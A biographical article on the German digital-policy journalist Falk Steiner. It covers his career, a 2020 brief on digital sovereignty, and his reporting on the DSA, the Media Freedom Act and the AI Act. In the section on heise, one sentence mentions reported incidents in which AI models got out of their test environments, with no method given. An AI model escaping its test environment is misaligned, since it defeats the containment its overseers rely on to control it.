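# Falk Steiner: career and reporting on German and EU digital policy

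## Education and early career

Falk Steiner is a German journalist who writes about digital policy. He covers both Berlin and Brussels because the EU writes many of the rules in this field, while German ministries and agencies help shape and later apply them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's short profile *Falk Steiner* lists his subjects as data protection, cybersecurity, copyright, net neutrality (the principle that network operators treat all traffic alike), market regulation, radio spectrum and cryptography policy. He became an editor at Europe.Table, a professional briefing on EU politics, and has also written for the technology news site heise online.

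Steiner studied political science in Bonn and Berlin. According to reframe[Tech]'s *Falk Steiner*, a profile on the website of a Bertelsmann Stiftung project, he concentrated on digital, European, foreign and security policy and on the history of political ideas. The profile gives no university, degree or year for his studies. It also says he grew up with home computers and, from the mid-1990s, with TCP/IP, the set of protocols that carries data across the internet.

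Steiner's longest documented post before Europe.Table was at Deutschlandfunk, Germany's national public radio station for news and information. He spent six years there as a correspondent in Berlin, covering political and digital debates, then moved to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, where he worked from March 2019 to May 2020. These dates suggest that he joined Deutschlandfunk around 2013, but neither profile gives a starting year or names any of his broadcasts.

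mySociety's *Felix Sieker*, a profile of another member of the foundation's staff, describes the Bertelsmann Stiftung as one of Europe's largest operating foundations. An operating foundation mainly runs projects and publishes studies of its own, where others mainly hand out grants. Steiner was Senior Expert for digitalisation in its Megatrends programme. The job took him out of daily news for fifteen months and into policy advice.

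The Bertelsmann Stiftung profile of Steiner lists several other jobs without dates, so their order and length are unknown. He worked for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), which lobbies and sues on behalf of consumers, and for the Brunswick Group, an international consultancy that advises companies on communications and public affairs. The profile gives no job title for vzbv or Brunswick, whose consumer and corporate constituencies often want different things from a digital law. He was also an editor or writer for the weekly newspaper Die Zeit, the news magazine Der Spiegel, the Berlin daily Der Tagesspiegel and the left-leaning national daily taz, but the profile does not show which he edited for and which he only wrote for.

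Steiner left the foundation in May 2020, and Europe.Table's archive holds articles by Steiner (2021) from mid-September of that year, which also leaves a gap of more than a year. One or more of the undated jobs may fall in this gap, but neither profile places them there.

### The 2020 brief on digital sovereignty

The best evidence of Steiner's thinking on digital policy before Europe.Table is a policy brief he wrote with Viktoria Grzymek, a project manager in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's "Ethics of Algorithms" project. Steiner had already left the foundation when the English version, *Digital Sovereignty in the EU*, came out. The foundation dates it to 2 July 2020, just after Germany took over the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Another of the foundation's publications, *Digital Sovereignty as a European public good*, notes that the German government had made "digital sovereignty"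 a declared goal of that presidency and that the term was very vague. The brief does not mark who wrote which part, so its argument belongs to both authors.

In *Digitale Souveränität in der EU*, Steiner and Grzymek (2020) begin by complaining that politicians kept saying Europe depended too heavily on foreign technology, yet there were no convincing empirical studies of how dependent it was and little political will to find out. They found this surprising given how loud the debate had become.

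They then explain how Europe got into this position. American governments had treated the internet as a strategic matter since the 1990s, keeping foreign markets open and protecting intellectual property. China started later, but it sealed off its network and pushed many foreign investors into joint ventures with Chinese partners, then exported its technology with state support. European governments relied on national successes. The brief's example is Nokia, which held almost half the world market for mobile phones in 2007 but 7.8 percent at the start of 2012.

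The long middle section concerns 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. In 2015 the EU set itself the aim of fast mobile data everywhere. Its members managed to coordinate the radio frequencies, but 28 states then awarded them in 28 separate procedures, each with its own conditions. When the United States shut out the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, two of only five suppliers worldwide, European governments came under pressure to follow. Steiner and Grzymek separate three fears that the public debate tended to run together:

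- Chinese law might oblige the companies to help with espionage that nobody could detect or contain.
- Someone in China might switch off parts of a network, or all of it, through remote maintenance.
- Huawei and ZTE might drive the remaining suppliers out of the market, which would leave Europe with no alternative and make the first two dangers more likely.

The third is a question of industrial policy, which a security check on one piece of equipment would not settle. Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats and company representatives lobbied each member state separately. The EU published its "5G toolbox" in January 2020, nine months into the debate, and the brief calls it little more than an urgent appeal to keep to common minimum standards.

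Steiner and Grzymek quote Chancellor Angela Merkel, who described digital sovereignty as the ability of individuals and society to shape the digital transformation for themselves, without protectionism or censorship. They also discuss a stricter definition by Annegret Bendiek and Martin Schallbruch, who define it as the capacity of a subject of international law, such as a state, to control and steer cyberspace. Steiner and Grzymek consider this second definition a good start but too narrow, since it barely covers supply chains or cross-border services. In their own working definition, an entity is digitally sovereign if it can decide for itself how its identified dependencies will develop and has the powers it needs to do so.

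The word "identified" is important here because a government cannot make decisions about dependencies it has never identified. By this definition, it lacks sovereignty over them, however many powers it holds. The definition also allows for dependence. A state may knowingly keep buying a foreign product because it is cheap and easy to replace, or because the seller's country is a close partner.

In the brief, Steiner and Grzymek use the supply of potatoes to show what identifying a dependency involves. Farmers plant and harvest potatoes with large machines full of software. The imagined machine comes from a manufacturer in East Westphalia that is 60 percent family-owned. Its electronics come from China, Taiwan and South Korea. A British contractor supplies the control software and has it written in India and checked for quality in the United States. A German firm supplies the sensor controls,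 which engineers in Japan develop and maintain. Some of the hardware can be replaced, but the software cannot, because the service contract forbids it and only the current supplier knows the code. Steiner and Grzymek conclude that the farmer and the manufacturer do not necessarily decide whether there are potatoes on German shelves.

The potato harvester example illustrates well how far a supply chain reaches, but it is flawed as a test. The brief says that real control over the machine lies with the German family and the American quality team. Yet it concludes that the supplier does not work within a stable legal system, because Chinese courts are an instrument of political will. The same sentence appears word for word further down the page, in the analysis of a 5G network with Huawei equipment, where it fits. In the potato case, China supplies only raw materials and some of the component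 manufacturing, and the brief never shows how that would give Chinese courts power over the manufacturer. The brief does call the exercise freehand and cursory. Still, if the scheme gives the same verdict for a German harvester and a Huawei-equipped network, it does not yet distinguish between cases as intended.

They propose what they call strategic dependence management. The EU would first list its present and foreseeable dependencies, then rank them by how critical they are and how easily it could reduce them. It would then either build up its own capacity or accept the dependence. They compare checking Huawei or ZTE whenever a scandal comes up to man-marking in football, and argue that Europe should switch to zonal marking. They also want others to become at least as dependent on Europe as it is on them.

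The brief acknowledges that the difficulty is political. Digital policy touches almost every other field, so pursuing these aims consistently would come close to giving the EU full powers over all of them, at least for a time, which the brief calls illusory. It suggests testing whether governments would accept further integration within limits of time and subject, but does not say which powers should move to the EU first. Reiners (2021) cites the brief in *Die Digitalisierungsstrategie der Europäischen Union*, a study of the EU's digital strategy.

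### How an EU digital law is made and enforced

A reporter on German and EU digital policy has to follow both how laws are made and how they are enforced. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each work out a position on the draft. Negotiators from the three institutions then settle a common text in closed-door talks known as the trilogue, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. Many recent digital laws are regulations, which apply directly in every member state but still have to be enforced. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms must handle illegal content and other risks, the Commission supervises the largest providers, and national authorities supervise most of the others. Each state therefore has to name its authorities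 and give them powers and a procedure for fines, which in Germany requires a national law.

Berlin matters long before an EU law takes effect because the federal ministries work out the position that Germany defends in the Council. In September 2021, in the weeks around a federal election, Steiner set out which ministries were concentrating on which EU digital files. Negotiations in Brussels continued during the change of power, and the outgoing government still set Germany's priorities. The coalition that followed tied its plans to the EU. Steiner (2021) quoted the statement in its agreement that a digital awakening "can only succeed within a progressive European framework".

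Governments also keep arguing for their positions after the Council has fixed its own. In October 2023, Steiner (2023) reported on a German government paper on the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. The trilogue was already under way, but the arrival of ChatGPT and similar systems had reopened the debate, and the German government now wanted two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI. In such talks, the country that holds the Council presidency negotiates for all the member governments. Steiner (2022) reported that one of the main open points before the DSA trilogue was dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The French presidency had promised a solution.

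After a law passes, delays tend to arise at the national level. The Digital Services Act has applied throughout the EU since 17 February 2024. Two months later, Steiner (2024) wrote that other countries' Digital Services Coordinators, the national authorities for the law, had already started work, while Germany was taking longer "once again".

The delay was longer for the AI Act. The German government's bill, in the version before the Bundestag, names the responsible authorities and sets out their tasks, how they must cooperate and the procedure for fines. It also gives the EU's deadline for these measures, 2 August 2025. Germany missed that date, as the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute for the digital society, noted in its comments on an earlier draft. The finished law (KI-MIG, its German abbreviation) came into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year late. On that day the Bundesnetzagentur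 became Germany's market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office for the AI Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

The Bundesnetzagentur is Germany's federal regulator for telecommunications, post, energy and railways, and its coordinator for the DSA. heise online's *AI Act*, a news report on the bill, describes it as slowly turning into a "super-authority". It was one of several candidates to supervise AI. The federal and state data protection commissioners wanted sole charge and had support from their European colleagues, while others argued for a new body. Supervision by the commissioners would have given the sixteen federal states more say over how Germany applies the AI Act.

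## Reporting on EU digital law at Europe.Table

Europe.Table is a professional briefing, a newsletter on a single field for people who follow it for a living. It appears in German and English. Its publisher, Table.Briefings, also known as Table.Media, promises subscribers delivery at 6 a.m., short explanations of new legislation and a guide to who is working on which file. It sells group licences and access through an institution's own network. The company says in *About us* that its briefings together have more than 1,000 organisations as customers. Sebastian Turner, a former publisher of Der Tagesspiegel, founded the company. In the interview *Qualitätsjournalismus als Geschäftsmodell* ("Quality journalism as a business model"), he discusses briefings for decision-makers.

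An issue from early July 2023, for example, opens with a letter to the reader from Steiner's colleague Lukas Knigge about nature protection law. Two long features follow, one of them by Steiner, and then short news items signed with an abbreviation or the name of a news agency.

A briefing can leave out most of the background that Deutschlandfunk's correspondents have to include for a general radio audience, who cannot go back a paragraph. Steiner's feature in the July issue mentions LIBE, CULT, IMCO and PEGA, all committees of the European Parliament, without spelling out their names. Briefing readers also get a story in instalments. Over two days in April 2024, Steiner reported that the Commission had threatened TikTok's owner ByteDance with coercive measures over the reward system in its TikTok Lite app, that TikTok had submitted the missing risk assessment, and that ByteDance was suspending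 the rewards. Early access to texts is also valuable. In January 2023, Steiner described a draft law on broadband expansion that Europe.Table had obtained before the Commission presented it.

Steiner's author archive holds articles from at least 13 September 2021 to 24 April 2024. The briefing was very new when he started. On 13 October 2021, he welcomed readers to its 42nd edition, so it began in mid-August if it came out every working day. The last date in the archive does not show when he left the staff. Table.Briefings now lists Corinna Visser as the editor for digital policy.

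Most of the full articles are available only to subscribers. Other readers see the headline and the first few lines, which usually give the news and sometimes an assessment, but rarely the reasons for that assessment.

### The range of his subjects

In May 2022 Ylva Johansson, the EU's home affairs commissioner, proposed a law against images of child sexual abuse online. Opponents called its most disputed part "chat control" because it could force providers to search private messages. Within days, Steiner reported massive criticism of the plan and a split in the German government, where Nancy Faeser's interior ministry "expressly" welcomed the draft.

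His later reports on the proposal mix news with judgement. In October 2023, Johansson appeared before the Parliament's home affairs committee to answer accusations, including that she was too close to companies selling software that detects abuse material. Steiner reported that she responded to none of them. He also wrote that she saw no fault with herself, which was his interpretation. In November he described the atmosphere between her and members of the Parliament as "toxic", explaining that members from every political group considered her proposal contrary to fundamental rights. He also reported that Javier Zarzalejos, the member steering the law through Parliament, was very satisfied with the position the groups had agreed and thought it struck the right balance.

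Steiner took sides more openly on data protection. When the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, turned five in May 2023, he agreed with its critics that data protection often gets in the way. "This is precisely what was intended", he added, since people should be able to set the conditions under which others use data about them. The same month he interviewed Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor. In July he reported that the European Court of Justice had ruled, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's cartel office, that competition authorities may examine data protection violations.

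Steiner published three articles on technology sanctions in three days around Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The first, "Technology sanctions would hit Russia hard", appeared the day before the invasion and returned to digital sovereignty, the theme of his 2020 brief. He wrote that Europeans usually use the term to mean fewer dependencies in their supply chains, while Russia officially aims for far-reaching autonomy. On 24 February he interviewed Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, who explained how Washington could block unlicensed exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The third article appeared on 25 February, with EU export limits on the way, under the more cautious headline "indirectly effective".

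He also wrote well outside digital policy, on Germany's coalition talks in 2021, the minimum tax for large corporations and the EU's asylum policy.

### The Digital Services Act from draft to enforcement

The DSA comes up throughout the archive, as do doubts about whether it would be properly enforced. In March 2022, before the DSA was finished, Steiner wrote that without enforcement it was questionable how effective the DSA, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (a sister law for the most powerful platforms) would be. He pointed to the GDPR, which the EU had largely left national authorities to enforce, with poor results in places.

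Steiner's early DSA items report news without commentary. In October 2021, for example, he covered a joint appeal by 30 associations, consumer organisations and environmental groups. They wanted online marketplaces to face much stricter liability than the Commission had drafted for what other traders sell through them.

By February 2022 the three EU institutions were negotiating. Steiner reported that France, which held the Council presidency, wanted both platform laws settled before its presidential election, but that the Parliament felt no such pressure. On 14 April he named two main points still open, dark patterns and a demand from the Parliament. The negotiators agreed on 23 April after 16 hours, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The French run-off was the next day, which fits Steiner's account of the pressure to finish.

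The law's strictest duties fall on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission put the fashion retailer Zalando in this group in April 2023, and on 28 June Steiner reported that the company was going to court over the decision. He cited its co-founder Robert Gentz, who objected to the way the Commission had counted. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Gentz told the Financial Times that the Commission had judged Zalando by its visitors and other companies by their users, which he called "unequal treatment". Zalando (2023) also argued that it was mainly a retailer selling its own stock and posed no systemic risk of spreading harmful or illegal content. In September 2025 an EU court dismissed the case, as reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* (2025). The Commission had counted more than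 83 million monthly users.

User numbers were at issue again in December 2023, when the Commission added three pornography sites to the list. The sites were Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos, according to *European Commission designates second set of Very Large Online Platforms*, a notice from CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. Steiner reported that the operators had stated that they had fewer than 45 million users, but that the Commission doubted their method and made its own assessment. He opened this item with both positions and the Zalando item with only the company's complaint, and did not say in either opening who was right.

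Steiner was much less reserved about Germany. In early August 2023, the federal digital ministry presented a draft law that would make the Bundesnetzagentur the country's Digital Services Coordinator. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung explained that the office was to be independent and free from instructions. In an article listed in Table.Briefings' *Digital Services Act*, Steiner reported that the draft immediately drew sharp criticism for how it divided up the remaining tasks.

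The quarrel was still unresolved on 31 October, when he published "DSA: competence wrangling at an inopportune time". He wrote that disputes over who is responsible for what are the one political constant in Germany. This one annoyed him because it was blocking an important law just when the war between Israel and Hamas made effective regulation of platforms urgent. Table.Briefings' *DSA* (2023) includes a photograph of Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the DSA, captioned with the question of whom he should call in Germany.

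Bündnis F5 (2023), an alliance of five civil society organisations including Wikimedia Deutschland and Reporters Without Borders, shared his irritation and used almost the same word, "Kompetenzgerangel". It feared that users would suffer from a power struggle between ministries and that scattering responsibilities would slow down their complaints. Steiner reported in December that the division of tasks had stayed controversial until the very end, and the Bundestag did not pass the law until 21 March 2024, a month after the DSA had begun to apply to platforms of all sizes. Steiner wrote that the version it passed set up an independent body inside the Bundesnetzagentur as coordinator.

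His point about the war is weaker, because the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, did not wait for Germany. Steiner had already reported on 15 October, in Table.Briefings' *DSA application* (2023), that the Commission had begun its first investigations much earlier than it intended. It also worked around the missing coordinators by making agreements with the French and Irish authorities and asking the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia for help. By mid-November, Germany's state media authorities had sent the Commission 510 pieces of content they considered illegal or borderline. The introduction to his Table.Briefings article on this points out the irony that these authorities were supplying most of Breton's cases even though they stood to get nothing out of the German dispute.

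The dispute was partly habit, but it also had a legal basis. In Germany the federal states regulate the media, partly to keep the federal government out of it. A law on how platforms treat speech affects that arrangement, so the states had a reason to argue about who enforces it, even if they and the ministries took too long.

### Surveillance and media freedom

In one of his earliest articles, "When the data protection supervisory authority looks the other way", published on 21 September 2021, Steiner wrote about NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware and licenses it to law enforcement agencies. He placed the case between legal action and illegal spying, and thought it showed how large the gaps in European data protection law were, both in the system and in how authorities applied it.

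The system does have a gap, because the GDPR does not cover police work against crime, which falls under a separate directive, and EU data protection law does not cover national security at all. The charge that authorities looked away does not hold for all of them. Six days before the article came out, the Commission told the European Parliament (2021) that Hungary's data protection authority had opened an investigation into Pegasus on its own initiative on 5 August and had the power to examine secret surveillance. The Commission was still waiting for the results, so this does not show that the investigation was a serious one.

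In a feature of 2 July 2023, Steiner argued at length that the European Media Freedom Act had lofty aims but that the draft was modest and, in too many places, far too vague. The law was meant to protect the media from political control. The Commission had proposed it after the killings of the journalists Ján Kuciak in Slovakia and Daphne Caruana Galizia in Malta, and after several governments had used spyware on reporters.

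Steiner presents the German states' case fairly before criticizing them. They argued that the EU had no power to regulate the media directly and could at most pass a directive, which each country would implement in its own way. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, issued a formal reprimand. The Council's legal service then found no major problem with the EU's competence, which Steiner calls a political embarrassment for the states. The Commission had complained that Germany was effectively siding with Hungary and Poland. Steiner accepts that the three countries' reasons were completely different, but says reasons are secondary when it comes to finding a majority.

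The main target is the Council's position on surveillance, which allowed governments to use spyware against journalists where national security was under threat. Agence Europe's *European Media Freedom Act, 60 associations urge EU Council to reconsider its position* reports that 60 associations protested in an open letter. In the full feature, printed in Table.Briefings, Steiner insists that neither Viktor Orbán's government nor Poland's was the main force behind this position. France had submitted the proposal, and Austria wanted similar changes.

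Steiner quotes the French conservative Geoffroy Didier (the article swaps his first name and surname), who called on President Macron to give up the plan to spy on journalists legally. He quotes nobody who defends the plan, and explains the French proposal only by the country's "tradition of an exceedingly strong state". The governments had a better argument, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Readers may reject that argument, but the article does not mention it.

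Steiner also criticizes Germany, though he gives its side more space. He quotes Claudia Roth, the minister of state for culture, who wrote that further improvements were desirable in the relationship between the protection of sources and national security. He adds that Roth had led the negotiations for Germany with no notable success, and that Berlin was once again leaving it to the European Parliament to fix the problems. German investigators had also tapped the press telephone of the climate group Last Generation, which Steiner considers harmless compared with the targeted spying in Poland and Hungary. That is rather lenient, since the people who call a press line are mostly journalists, whom the law was meant to protect.

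Steiner warned that the act could end up as the opposite of what was intended, a set of minimum criteria that even the problem states could meet without changing much. Negotiators were already speculating that the Commission might withdraw it. Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible, said she was determined to get the law through, and Steiner answered that she would have to be judged on that.

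By that measure she did fairly well. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023. According to the International Press Institute's *Watching the watchdogs* (2024), the explicit national security exemptions disappeared from the text. Governments may now put journalists under surveillance only case by case, for an overriding reason of public interest and with prior approval from a judicial authority. So Berlin's hope in the Parliament, which Steiner had mocked, had some basis. He reported the deal under the headline "more media protection – but shortcomings remain". Most of the act has applied since 8 August 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Media freedom in the EU*.

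## Reporting on artificial intelligence and work for heise online

The European Parliament approved both the European Media Freedom Act and the AI Act on 13 March 2024. Steiner reported on the Media Freedom Act. His archive lists ten articles from between 25 February and 27 March, on subjects from telecoms to asylum policy. Judging by their headlines and openings, none is mainly about AI. A colleague may have been covering the AI Act, since newsrooms tend to divide up major legislation.

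The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as real-time biometric surveillance in public places, with some exceptions for the police, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024). High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must meet safety requirements before they go on the market. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and most other systems face few or no special duties. Separate rules require providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to document how they built the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which could range from fake nude images to help with building weapons, according to heise online's *AI regulation*. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, originally due on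 2 August 2026, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to Scheja & Partners' *Digital Omnibus on the AI Regulation*, and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Two of Steiner's Europe.Table articles deal with the AI Act. In the earlier one, from March 2022, he warned about weak enforcement, and the warning has held up fairly well. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Niestadt (2026) lists the late naming of national authorities among the reasons the AI Act fell behind schedule. Steiner's comparison with the GDPR works best for high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly supervise, and less well for general-purpose models, whose providers the Commission supervises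 itself. Niestadt also mentions missing technical standards, a problem that stricter enforcement would not have solved.

In October 2023, Steiner reported on Germany's call for two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI. The EU's final AI Act has two tiers, so Germany got what it wanted, at least in outline.

Steiner may also have touched on AI in his 27 March 2024 article on the Commission's guidelines for how large platforms should prepare for elections. The guidelines cover deepfakes and other AI-generated content, but the article's opening mentions only disinformation and attempts to influence voters.

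In these articles, Steiner covers how well the EU would enforce its AI rules and how strictly it should regulate general-purpose models. In their openings, he gives no view on whether people could lose control of powerful AI systems or on other extreme risks, though he may have written about such risks elsewhere.

### Work for heise

Steiner's Europe.Table archive ends in April 2024, before the Digital Omnibus on AI, the German law on AI supervision and the Commission's dealings with AI companies in 2026. Any articles he wrote on these subjects would have appeared elsewhere, perhaps at heise online, which covers them. For example, *EU-Kommission an KI-Firmen* (2026), a heise online social media post of 12 September, links to an article about the Commission's first steps after several incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. The post does not name an author, so it is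 not evidence of Steiner's own reporting or opinions.

Steiner's clearest link to heise online's publisher is his appearance on *Auslegungssache*, the data protection podcast of c't, a computer magazine owned by the same company. The episode list in c't's *Auslegungssache 129* describes episode 110 as a special on the European election of 9 June 2024, in which Steiner discussed digital policy before and after the vote with Joerg Heidrich and Holger Bleich. He had already written about the election for Europe.Table, in January on how foreign powers could influence it and in March on the EU's plans to protect it from manipulation.

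The date would fit a move from Europe.Table to heise, but a podcast appearance does not show that he was already writing for heise online, or whether he was an employee or a freelancer. The Bertelsmann Stiftung profile is undated, calls him a "Journalist and Expert for Digital Policy" and does not mention heise. It is therefore unclear when he started at heise online, what his role there is and which other outlets he works for now.
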